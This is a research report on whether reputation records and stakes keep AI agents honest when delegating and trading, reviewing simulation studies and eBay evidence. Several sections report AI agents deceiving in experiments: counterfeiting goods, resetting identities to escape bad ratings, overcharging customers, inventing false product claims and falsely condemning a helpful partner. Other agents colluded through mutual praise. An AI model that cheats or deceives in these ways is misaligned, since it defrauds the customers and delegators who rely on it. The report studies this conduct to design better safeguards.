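The left side is what the agent can steal per dollar, and the right side is what it can earn per dollar by staying honest forever. At β = 0.9, the left side is 0.70 and the right side is 0.60. If β rises to 0.95, the right side doubles to 1.20, and a better reputation strengthens the incentive to be honest instead. The agent with $6,000 would then give up $7,200 in fees for a theft worth about $3,800.

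This is a problem for Tomašev and colleagues' proposal to relax spending caps for agents with strong reputations. If β is low, the caps may be lifted just as theft becomes worthwhile.

How much of the record survives a theft also matters. Suppose the agent keeps its name and customers treat the theft as one very bad rating that counts for a tenth of its score. F drops from 0.9 to 0.81, but M rises slightly because there is more evidence about the agent. Its business falls only from $6,000 to about $5,850. A marketplace that simply averages ratings would hardly punish the theft. Gatta and colleagues find that theft generally pays in fewer situations if the agent must start again from nothing.

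### The price of a stake

A stake reduces what the agent keeps after a theft. To remove the immediate temptation even for an agent with a perfect record, which handles v = $10,000, the stake per dollar has to be at least

κˢ = (θ − f − κᴿ/v)/(1 − a)

The required stake is about 0.61 of the value the agent handles, or $6,080 for $10,000. Honest agents also have to provide this stake, and tying up the money costs each one $182 per period, or about 30 percent of its $600 in fees.

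The stake can be smaller if the agent cares about its future business. At β = 0.9, the slow-reputation version of the model gives a stake of about $790, which costs an honest agent only $24 per period. Reputation couldn't prevent the theft by itself, but it reduces the necessary stake by almost 90 percent.

Stakes have other drawbacks. Gatta and colleagues show that a larger stake never makes an honest agent work harder and may make it put in less effort. Good work attracts more business, which requires a bigger stake, so good work becomes less profitable. They recommend a stake no larger than needed to prevent theft. The burden would be smaller if the stake earned interest or if the agent could post assets it has little other use for.

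The choice between $790 and $6,080 depends on β, which A can't observe. B's company knows whether it is planning to expand or about to run out of money. If it expects to close next week, future fees are worth almost nothing to it, and a $790 stake won't stop B from stealing.

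## Do AI agents behave better when their record is at stake?

Reputation theory assumes that agents weigh the gain from cheating against the business they would lose. A language model may instead fail to connect a lie today with a lost customer next week, or it may stay honest even when cheating would be profitable. Researchers have tested this by putting models into simulated games and markets. A visible record greatly improved behaviour in some simulations, but in others it did little or made customers worse off.

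### Public gossip

Zhu and colleagues report the clearest success. They had language models play the donation game from their theoretical analysis, testing four chat models and four that they class as reasoning models, which are better at working through a problem step by step. In each run, nine agents played 36 rounds. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Each agent met every other agent once and was the donor in four of its eight meetings. Every agent was prompted to care only about its own long-term payoff.

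In the ALIGN system, the recipient posts a public message about the donor after each round, in one of five tones that range from praise to harsh criticism. Donors can read all earlier messages before deciding whether to help. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. A reward in the next round was worth 99 percent of the same reward now (γ = 0.99), except in the last column.

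| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chat models* | | | | |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
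| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |

Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped anybody. With gossip, all eight helped most of the time.

The last two columns cover cases where helping is not in an agent's interest, either because everyone knows which round is the last or because γ is below c/b, which is 0.2 here. Cooperation should collapse in both cases. The reasoning models mostly behaved as the theory predicts, although Kimi-K2 still helped about half the time at γ = 0.1. GPT-4o Mini kept helping almost regardless of the conditions. The two groups were about equally cooperative on average in the endless game, but the reasoning models stopped much more readily when helping was no longer in their interest. If B runs on a reasoning model, A can expect good behaviour while B has future business to protect, but much less once B knows it is doing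 its last job.

The models' written explanations fit this pattern. DeepSeek in reasoning mode compared the 1 unit it would save by refusing with the 5 it would lose each time a future donor refused it. A Gemini agent that refused to help wrote that its partner would never be able to repay it, but did not consider that other agents would hear about the refusal.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market with six sellers and six buyers. High quality costs the seller more, and a buyer gains from an expensive customised product only if the quality is high. When buyers could post public reviews, sellers run by DeepSeek in reasoning mode raised their share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 percent, and buyers went from choosing the customised product 8 percent of the time to 95 percent. Kimi-K2's sellers also reached 99 percent, up from 26 percent, but their buyers chose the customised product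 only 38 percent of the time. Those sellers earned no more for their honesty, and their average earnings were slightly lower than without reviews, though the drop is small enough to be chance.

Gossip also worked fairly well when some agents behaved badly. When one member always refused to help, criticism of it accumulated and the others helped it less and less. Two colluders that praised each other and slandered everyone else earned less than the honest agents under most models. Some agents made false reports without being told to. For example, a Qwen agent publicly condemned a donor that had helped it.

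When agents could send only a 1 or a 0 instead of full messages, cooperation dropped sharply unless the prompt explained which one was good. Even with that explanation, several models did worse than with full messages. A registry that publishes only a number may lose some of the benefit seen here.

The setting favored reputation in other ways. Each agent made only four decisions as a donor, and the game that the prompt described as endless stopped after 36 rounds. No agent could come back under a new name. The prompt also suggested a standard game theory test, checking whether a single departure from the plan would benefit the agent. Without that hint, o4-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning mode helped every time, but Kimi-K2's rate of helping fell from 73 to 46 percent and Llama's from 94 to 58 percent.

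### Walking away from bad partners

Agents in ALIGN can't choose whom they meet, but RepuNet lets agents drop partners. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) present the system in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems).

1. After two agents deal with each other, each writes a short description of the other's reputation and gives it a score from −1 to 1, taking its earlier opinion into account. It also updates its view of its own reputation.
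2. An agent that is pleased or annoyed with its partner may tell a third agent, which then revises its own opinion of that partner.
3. Each agent decides whether to keep the other as a possible partner. It can drop somebody because of gossip, but it can't add a partner that it has only heard about.

The language model makes all of these judgements without a scoring formula. Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in a prisoner's dilemma, a shared-resource problem, and an investment game in which one agent sends money to another and hopes to get some back. Cooperation broke down in all three without RepuNet and survived with it. Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and shut out those that exploited others.

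When Ren and colleagues removed any one component, cooperation fell and sometimes collapsed. The benefit therefore came from all the components together, including the freedom to walk away, and not from the records alone. Zhu and colleagues object that the experiment started with some altruistic agents. That would have given cooperation a head start that a market of rival companies may not have.

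Unlike people, the agents preferred to pass on good news about others, which should worry anyone who plans to pool agents' reports. If B treats one customer in ten badly, a pool of reports from agents like these may contain plenty of praise and hardly any complaints.

### Ratings alone, and ratings with a warrant

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which sellers had more ways to cheat. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each condition five times. A good product cost the seller $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A poor one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. A seller that passed off a poor product as a good one made a profit of $6 instead of $4, and the buyer lost $4. Buyers learned the true quality after paying and gave a thumbs up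 or down, which others saw after a delay. Later in the game, sellers could also wipe their ratings and start again.

In each round, the researchers interviewed every seller separately from the game and kept the answers out of the seller's memory. When asked to imagine that the round was the last, the sellers always said they would switch to poor quality. In 63 percent of interviews they said they would take a new identity to escape bad reviews, and in 43 percent they said they would exploit the opening rounds, when buyers had no ratings to judge them by.

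These are answers to hypothetical questions with two options. The identity question told sellers to assume that their own past fraud had earned them many bad reviews, which often wasn't true. The sellers' actions are better evidence. They reset their identities 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller, which is still a lot for a ten-round market. About 26 percent of the items they listed in these runs were counterfeits, meaning poor products advertised as good.

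That is much less cheating than would have maximized profit. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on sale, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. With a budget of $18 per round, a seller could earn $54 from nine counterfeits or $16 from four honest good products. A seller that understood this and cared only about profit would have sold only counterfeits. GPT-4o's restraint may have come from its training, or from the statement in the sellers' prompt that a higher rating might attract more buyers. Either way, we can learn little from the experiment about what happens when bad ratings drive customers away.

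Lei and colleagues then let sellers attach a *warrant*, a stake of $8 behind the claim that a product was good. A buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and take the $8. A seller caught cheating lost $2 on the sale instead of making $6. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, cheating under a warrant earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when p is above one-quarter.

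The table gives averages per run. The last three rows come from runs in which the researchers posted bad news in the sellers' chat channel before trading began.

| Condition | Counterfeits sold, ratings only | Counterfeits sold, with warrants | Buyers' gain, ratings only | Buyers' gain, with warrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added pressure | 45.8 | 14.0 | $776 | $1,485 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 | $1,432 | $1,584 |
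| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 | $1,447 | $1,565 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | $1,351 | $1,450 |

Without added pressure, warrants cut counterfeit sales by about 70 percent and nearly doubled the buyers' gain. Sellers' profits also rose, from $1,234 to $1,625. Most of the buyers' extra gain came from an increase in genuine good products, from 216 to 365 per run, and less than a fifth came from the fall in counterfeits.

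With warrants available, sellers made $84 from 14 counterfeits, or $6 each, which is what a cheat earns when unpunished. Unless these figures leave out penalties, no seller forfeited a stake, so each of the 14 counterfeits either carried no warrant or went unchallenged. The threat of losing a stake seems to have changed how sellers behaved without being carried out. But sellers could still cheat safely by offering no warrant to buyers who didn't insist on one.

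Warrants made little difference to the number of counterfeits in the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that pressure on profit margins weakens the case for honesty, but the honest margin stayed at $4. The platform fixed all prices, so the price war was only a message that competitors had cut theirs. The price-war figures are weak evidence in either direction because there were five runs and their results varied widely.

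Another odd result is that sellers under pressure cheated much less than sellers under no pressure, even with ratings alone. The sellers under pressure could talk to one another, and according to Lei and colleagues the others could not. Talking may have made them more honest, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the bad news.

### Experts whose work is hard to judge

Buyers in that market could see what they had received, but customers who pay for legal advice or a repair often can't tell whether the work was necessary or whether the bill matches the work done. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used GPT-5.1 to simulate such a market with four experts and four consumers.

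Each consumer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems. An expensive one costs 6 and fixes both kinds. A consumer gains 10 if the expert fixes the problem, or gets a sure 1.6 by staying out of the market. The most profitable fraud is to give everyone the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. A consumer with a big problem then pays and still has the problem, so this fraud does leave evidence.

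The agents knew they would play 16 rounds. In half of the conditions, consumers could recognise each expert from one round to the next, and in the other half the experts' labels changed every round. Monitoring was private, so consumers couldn't share what they observed. Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets per condition.

Reputation had opposite effects depending on the experts' instructions. When the prompt told experts to maximise their own payoff, letting consumers recognise individual experts reduced the consumers' total gain over the 16 rounds from $160 to $55, less than the $102 they could have had by staying out of the market. Experts gained only about $16, so most of the consumers' loss benefited nobody. When experts had no stated objective, letting consumers recognise them raised the consumers' total from $103 to $184.

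In both cases, nearly all experts still planned to cheat consumers with big problems. Reputation reduced this slightly for experts with no stated objective and had no clear effect on the selfish ones. When Erlei and Meub made experts bill for the treatment they actually gave, reputation raised the market's total income under both sets of instructions, but mainly because more consumers took part in the early rounds.

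The consumers' behavior explains much of this. They focused on low prices and paid little attention to the incentives those prices gave experts. Once prices had fallen far enough, nearly all consumers bought in every round, even as they lost money. An expert that cheated therefore had little reason to expect fewer customers.

The experts' objectives mattered much more than their records. Experts told to care about fairness, or about the combined payoff, rarely left a big problem untreated, and total income rose to about $340–350, compared with $150–320 for the other two kinds. A company can give its own agents such an instruction, but A can't put one into B's prompt or check that B's company has.

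### A penalty that works from complaints

The experiments described so far used simple records such as messages, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, or a consumer's own memory. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked how a marketplace should calculate a penalty when it can't check sellers' claims and sees only complaints. They built simulated markets from real brands' catalogues, had 30 AI merchants in each market write product listings, and counted how many of the claims the merchants added were false.

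Under competitive pressure, merchants told to be honest still made up 63 to 80 percent of the claims they added, depending on the model. These false claims also swayed AI buyers. Given a choice between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, even the buyer that was hardest to fool picked the false one 80 percent of the time.

Yang and colleagues propose a rule called CARP. Each round, a merchant's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, recovers a little and then falls by

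P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is the level of complaints the rule tolerates, c sets the rule's overall severity, and λ sets how much harsher the rule is on trusted sellers. In the experiments, τ was about 0.075 and λ was about 3.6.

The forgiven level, τ, protects honest sellers from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues assume that about 5 percent of satisfied buyers do. A seller with 5 percent complaints is below τ and loses nothing. A real platform could estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as honest sellers are the largest group.

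The factor 1 + λr increases the penalty for trusted sellers, because buyers check their claims less carefully and so complain less often about the same lie. In the model, a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect score, so the penalty for the seller with the perfect score is made 4.6 times as severe to compensate. For example, if c = 1 and two sellers each have 17.5 percent complaints, which is 10 points above the forgiven level, a seller with 4.5 stars out of 5 (r = 0.9) loses 0.1 × 4.24 = 0.42, or about two stars. A seller with 1.5 stars (r = 0.3) loses about one star.

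The weak point is λ, which represents how much trust suppresses complaints. A platform can't estimate this from complaints because it never sees which buyers were misled and didn't complain. Yang and colleagues assume a value. If the true effect is smaller than they assume, a trusted seller is penalized too heavily for an unlucky week.

In the simulations, honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP. They kept 89 percent when the researchers removed the forgiven level, 91 percent under a strong flat penalty, and 96 percent under the beta rule, which counts every mistaken complaint. CARP also gave the best overall result on all four models, counting both misled buyers and honest sellers' lost sales.

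Cheats can try to stay just under the forgiven level. A liar who calculated perfectly could do this, but would mislead only about 2 percent of buyers. AI merchants that were told to try it misjudged the level, lied far too much and lost their reputations. The rule fails only when complaints about liars become almost as rare as mistaken complaints.

### When lying was free

CARP protects buyers by sending them elsewhere, which works even if the merchant keeps lying. Yang and colleagues compared four conditions to test whether the penalty would also make the merchant stop.

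- With no penalty, merchants lied freely.
- With no penalty and a bland note asking them to reflect, they lied just as much.
- With the CARP penalty and the same bland note, they still lied about as much, even though they could see their star ratings fall.
- With the penalty and a more specific note, called SPARC, false claims fell by about 60 percentage points on Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and by 17 and 34 points on GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had lied less to begin with.

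The SPARC note appears only after a merchant's score has dropped. It reminds the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider its last change, but doesn't mention honesty. Merchants went back to lying if the note disappeared once their score recovered, but stayed honest when the software kept the lesson in memory for the rest of the run.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, since they lied when it didn't affect their sales and stopped when it reduced them. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because none of the four conditions gave the SPARC note to a merchant whose score had not fallen. The researchers mention that merchants shown the note every round became honest even where lying didn't reduce sales. This suggests that the note's wording accounts for much of the change, whether or not lying leads to a real loss.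 The experiment does show that a falling score by itself hardly changed these models' behaviour.

Both SPARC and CARP are awkward to apply to delegation between companies. The SPARC note goes into the merchant's prompt, so B's company would have to install it and could remove it at any time. CARP needs a platform that collects complaints, calculates scores and steers buyers away from low-rated sellers. A and B have such a platform only if they trade in the same marketplace. CARP is therefore good evidence that a central body can run a better reputation system, but it doesn't show that reputation works without a central body.

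### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the agents knew when the game would end. In ALIGN, the same DeepSeek model with the same gossip helped every time in the endless game and never in the game with a known last round. Erlei and Meub's agents knew they had 16 rounds, and Lei and colleagues' sellers knew they had ten. In theory, reputation should do little in either case, so the cheating there doesn't show that AI agents ignore their reputations when a game has no known end.

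It also matters whether other agents can see the record, but these experiments don't isolate that effect well. Gossip made a very large difference in ALIGN, where partners never met twice and so private memory was useless. Erlei and Meub's consumers did meet the same experts again, but their private memories didn't keep the experts honest. Shared records might have helped, but only if the consumers had used them.

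The most important difference is probably whether customers act on what they know. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, a low score automatically reduced a merchant's sales. Lei and colleagues' buyers bought everything regardless of ratings, and Erlei and Meub's buyers returned to experts that had cheated them. A delegator therefore can't assume that its own agent will react sensibly to a bad record. A's company could instead take the decision away from the language model by writing a fixed rule that lowers B's spending limit after B breaks a promise.

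Agents' stated intentions are a poor guide to their behavior, which can be better or worse than they say. All of the GPT-4o sellers said they would cheat in a final round, yet most of what they sold was genuine. When Yang and colleagues explained in the prompt how lying would damage a merchant's reputation and sales, the merchants often wrote about correcting themselves, but roughly half of their added claims were still false. B's explanation of why it can be trusted should therefore count for much less than its receipts.

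In the GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 markets, all buyers and sellers within each market ran on the same model. Agents that share a model may interpret messages and ratings in the same way, but agents from rival companies might not.

Finally, the models are old. The newest named here, GPT-5.1, dates from November 2025. Newer models are much better at reasoning and, if ALIGN's results are a guide, will follow incentives more closely. That should make a record more effective if it is well designed and more dangerous if it is badly designed. In Lei and colleagues' market, GPT-4o sellers passed up most of the money they could have made from counterfeits, but a stronger model might sell more of them.

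## Do AI agents judge other agents' records well?

A bad record deters B's company only if other companies' agents read it sensibly and act on it, unlike the AI customers who kept going back to experts that had cheated them. Several research groups tested this directly in 2026. Most of the models noticed when a partner had failed but were much worse at deciding how to respond.

A delegator should weigh a record by how much evidence it contains, as the beta rule does. It should sometimes try a delegate it knows little about, because otherwise it can't discover a better one. After a failure, it should lower its estimate of the delegate, but only for work the failure is relevant to. It should pay for a check only when the check is worth the money.

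Suppose A thinks there is a 14 percent chance that B will botch a $500 order, and a $50 inspection before payment would prevent the loss. The inspection would save A $70 on average, more than it costs, so A should buy it. On a $200 order it would save only $28.

### How the best record can be the wrong choice

Suppose A can hire either B, which keeps three promises in four, or C, which keeps one in four. A doesn't know these rates. It gives each of them one job, and from then on it always hires the one with the higher share of kept promises so far.

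Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* that when an agent always hires whichever agent has the best record, its average loss can grow in proportion to the number of jobs. In their example, agent B succeeds at three in four jobs and agent C at one in four, and agent A tries each of them once. There is a one in sixteen chance that B fails its first job and C succeeds. A then never hires B again, because B's score stays at 0 while C's one success keeps its score above 0, however often it later fails. Over 100 jobs, A gets about 50 fewer successes than B would have delivered.

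The beta rule helps here because it gives B a score of 1/3 after its failure, not 0. If C fails its next four jobs, its score drops to 2/7 and A goes back to B. But the rule helps less when C is mediocre. If C keeps half its promises, its score will probably settle near 0.5, and there is about an 85 percent chance that A never returns to B.

A better method is to give little-known delegates a bonus. The *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, scores each delegate as

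share of promises kept + √(ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of the current job and *n* is how many jobs this delegate has had. Suppose B fails its only job, while C succeeds once and then fails twice. For the fifth job, B scores 0 + 1.27 = 1.27 and C scores 0.33 + 0.73 = 1.07, so A tries B again. The bonus shrinks as a delegate does more jobs, so A gradually settles on the better one.

The rule has two weaknesses in an open market. It ignores how much A could lose in a trial, so A should run its trials on small jobs. It also gives the largest bonus to agents with new names, including a cheat that has just reset its identity.

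### Fifty choices between two peers

Choi and colleagues tested whether language models get stuck in the same way. In each of 50 rounds, a model had to delegate a simple sum, such as 10 + 32, to one of two peers. One peer was right 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The model received a record of how often it had used each peer and how often that peer had been right. The prompt also included a reminder that a peer with few attempts might deserve another try.

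Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 times. All three tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs that peer was the worse one. The UCB algorithm usually came to favour the better peer while still trying the other.

This mistake does little harm, because using the worse peer for all 50 rounds loses only five correct answers on average. No method can reliably tell such similar peers apart in 50 rounds. Qwen's behaviour was more worrying when one peer was right only 10 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. It still often gave nearly every question to the worse peer, which loses about 20 correct answers. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models, but it also often got stuck on one peer.

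In a harder test, four different models answered graduate-level science questions, and each chose whose answer to read before revising its own. GPT-5 chose Qwen in 294 of 297 cases. Choi and colleagues describe this as fixation on an arbitrary early favourite, though Qwen was initially the most accurate of GPT-5's three possible partners. After one round of discussion, Mistral-7B had gone from the least accurate of the three to more accurate than Qwen, but GPT-5 hardly ever consulted it.

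### Changing a partner's history

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven newer models on 324 scenarios, each with three decisions. The instructions included every probability and cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly.

In one scenario, a partner has to do a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a large job of type X. For each job, the model can delegate to the partner for free or pay for a backup that never fails. The partner's skill at X is unrelated to its skill at Y, and a software change after the first job may alter its skill at X.

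If the partner succeeds at the first job, it has a 73.5 percent chance of succeeding at the last one. Failure at the last job costs 12, so delegating it costs 3.18 on average, less than the 3.5 for the backup. If the partner fails the first job, its chance of succeeding at the last drops to 51 percent. Delegating then costs 5.88 on average, so the model should buy the backup. The result of the Y job should make no difference.

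Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of cases in which the model's own earlier actions were the same but the evidence about the partner differed. The best choice changes in 31 pairs and stays the same in five. The table shows these results along with two tests from the main scenarios.

| Model | All three decisions right (324 scenarios) | Both choices right (36 pairs) | Needless tests bought (32 chances) | Informative first job chosen (15 chances) |
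|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 36 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 35 | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 34 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 29 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 31 | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 30 | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 29 | 14 | 3 |

(DeepSeek and Qwen lost some points because they gave answers that the software couldn't read.)

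Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek correctly changed or kept their choice in every pair, but they didn't always pick the right option. In one pair, the model has hired a partner under a basic contract and then learns that the work either passed or failed a quality check. It should keep the basic contract after a pass and pay extra for a performance contract after a fail. Gemini and Sonnet bought too much protection both times, choosing the performance contract after a pass and a guaranteed contract after a fail.

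If agent A insists on burdensome safeguards even after agent B has done well, B gains less from a good record and so has less reason to behave well.

### Needless tests and missed lessons

In 74 of the scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two partners before work began. Testing was worthwhile in 42 of them. In the other 32, six of the seven models bought a total of 108 needless tests, 61 of which saved nothing later. In another case, a test cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046 on average, yet all six models bought it. Skipping a worthwhile test was less common, though Haiku skipped eight of the 42.

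Some of the same models missed information they could have got from ordinary work. In one scenario, two advisers recommended different shipping routes, and Sonnet and Haiku reserved both. Reserving both costs slightly less at first than following the better adviser alone (1.837 against 1.860), but it reveals only that at least one route worked, not which one. Following one adviser reveals more and lowers the expected cost of all three jobs from 9.28 to 8.68.

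Chu and Huang compared seven such scenarios with versions that offered the information as a separate audit. Sonnet bought the audit all seven times but never chose the informative job. A delegator like this might pay to inspect B every week but never give one of B's rivals a small trial job.

These scenarios are much simpler than real delegation. They last three steps, and the partners follow rules that the model can read, whereas a real delegator has to estimate the odds itself. Still, Sol's results show that a current model can reason almost perfectly about whom to rely on when it knows the odds.

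### Trust measured in coins

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had models learn from experience whether a partner was reliable, without giving them the odds. Four agents in a game each know one part of a password. An agent can spend one of its four coins to check another agent's part, or it can submit the full password. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it, and if nobody submits one, the game kills an agent at random. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and Chen scripted the fourth. She compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games.

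When the scripted partner was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its checks from 4.9 to 1.3 per game, and GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made similar cuts. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7. In the games where the partner sometimes failed, 44 percent of Flash's agents survived, compared with 84 percent of GPT-5.1's. Almost all of Flash's deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. But the game penalizes delay heavily, so constant checking may do less harm when the checking agent has time to spare.

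The models reacted differently to failure. After the partner failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed nearly half of its checks at that partner, compared with 7 percent without any history. Sonnet checked the partner about as often as if the partner had never failed.

The timing of failures also affected where Sonnet aimed its checks. When the partner failed in games one and two, it received 57 percent of them. When it failed in games one and five, it received only 24 percent. This is strange, because both patterns contain two failures and the second includes a more recent one. If anything, early failures followed by good work suggest that the fault has been fixed. If this result carries over to real markets, a delegate could avoid suspicion by spacing out its thefts. But Chen ran each condition only ten times, with simple arithmetic puzzles and a partner that made scripted mistakes and never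 tried to deceive anyone.

### Descriptions of skill

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic work, including research questions, customer service and multi-step software calls. Eleven models from seven companies could each hand parts of a task to the others. Over 23,375 task runs, the researchers varied the information the delegating model had about its peers and counted how often it chose the peer with the highest pass rate on similar earlier work. A random choice would pick that peer roughly 10 percent of the time.

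| Information about peers | Delegations | Sent to the best peer |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Summary of public claims and leaderboards, in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% |
| Written assessments by two other models, in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% |
| Pass rates on earlier tasks, in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% |
| Pass rates on earlier tasks, available on request | 122 | 29.5% |

Models chose better with measured results than with descriptions, and the summary of public claims was worse than no information. They also chose better when they had to look up the pass rates themselves. Gao and colleagues suggest that a list in the prompt encourages models to pick a name without reading the details.

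Yet the quality of the finished work hardly changed. On the research questions, the models scored 40.7 percent when given only names and 40.8 percent when they could request pass rates. They rarely delegated, and those that could request pass rates delegated least. Delegations to the best peer therefore fell from about 48 to 36, even though their share of all delegations doubled.

It is also uncertain which peer was best, because some pass rates came from very few tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's score for following company policies, for example, came from only 11. The second-ranked peer may often have been just as good. Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation would raise scores by 15 to 31 percentage points, but they assume that peers would do as well on new tasks as they did on earlier ones.

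### Brands

Some models chose peers from their own developer more often than chance would predict. GPT-5.5 chose other OpenAI models at 3.65 times the chance rate, though it delegated only 52 times. The Claude models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose other Google models less often than chance. We can't tell favouritism from good judgement in this comparison, because a model from the same company may sometimes be the best choice.

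Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, found that changing the name or model family a subagent displays can change how much authority the delegating model gives it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) also reports that models have hidden preferences for particular sources, and suggests that the way a brand appears in training data affects how often and how favourably models present it. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the meanings models associate with their options bias which ones they explore. A well-known company might therefore win work that its record doesn't justify, while an honest newcomer might have to overcome an unfamiliar name as well as a short record.

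Of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently. A reputation system could also use this defence. A needs B's name to find B's record, but A's software could look up the record and show the language model only the results, without B's name.

### What prompts and scoring rules can fix

Explicit scores largely stopped the model from getting stuck on one peer. Choi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B two peers, one right 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen mostly used the worse peer in the last ten rounds in 50 percent of runs. That share fell to 23 percent when the prompt included the UCB formula, and to zero when a calculator worked out the scores and Qwen only had to choose. The researchers didn't repeat this with a stronger model, which might manage the formula without a calculator.

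They also built a system, MACE, in which software chooses the peer using a similar rule. In one test, each of ten agents saw a different passage, and only two passages helped answer the question. After five rounds of discussion, agents that chose their own partners gave exactly the right answer 23 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent under MACE. Replacing the statistics in the prompt with plain-language descriptions didn't help.

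MACE had a smaller advantage among four stronger models, raising final accuracy from 72 to 77 percent in the second half of the test. Choi and colleagues think this is because those models had similar abilities, so it mattered less which one an agent consulted. So the result doesn't show that stronger models explore better. MACE also learned from an answer key after every round, whereas A may wait months to learn whether B did well.

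Better estimates of a partner's reliability did less to improve decisions. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence so far. GPT-6 Luna corrected four mistakes but introduced three new ones, and Haiku corrected six but introduced five. Qwen3.8 got all three decisions right in 20 scenarios, up from 12, mainly because it gave fewer unreadable answers.

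So a model can know exactly how reliable B is and still choose badly. Chu and Huang suggest testing whether models choose better when they also see the expected cost of each option. A's company could also write a fixed rule, as it could for spending limits, that compares the price of an inspection with the loss it is likely to prevent.

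## What have reputation systems done in real markets?

Reputation has worked moderately well on eBay, where one company runs the market and ties each rating to a sale. It has worked much worse so far on ERC-8004, an open registry where almost anyone can review an AI agent. By mid-May 2026 the registry held about 155,000 reviews, and hardly any came with evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent.

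### Three studies of eBay

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured what a good record is worth in *The Value of Reputation on eBay*. An established, highly rated seller of vintage postcards sold matched pairs of lots, one lot of each pair under his usual name and the other under a new name. The goods and service were the same, so only the record differed. Buyers were willing to pay more when he used his usual name, and the difference was 8.1 percent of the selling price.

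This premium deters cheating only if the seller plans to stay in business. A seller who takes the money and ships nothing gains the whole price at once, as much as the premium brings in over about twelve honest sales. A second experiment compared fairly new seller names with and without one or two negative ratings, and the ratings did not change what buyers would pay. Perhaps buyers already discounted newcomers so heavily that a complaint did not lower their offers further.

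Established sellers had more to lose. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, compiled the histories of eBay sellers. A seller's sales grew by about 5 percent a week before the first negative rating and shrank by about 8 percent a week afterwards. Over ten weeks, a seller starting from 100 sales a week would rise to 163 at the first rate or fall to 43 at the second. Unlike the postcard experiment, this comparison wasn't randomised, so some of the decline may have come from whatever caused the complaint. Later negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first and did much less harm.

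Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving eBay than their lifetime average. This fits the theory of a known last round, though some of these sellers may have run into trouble, collected complaints and then given up. In either case, buyers would have had trouble seeing the decline, because the seller's record still consisted mostly of older, better sales.

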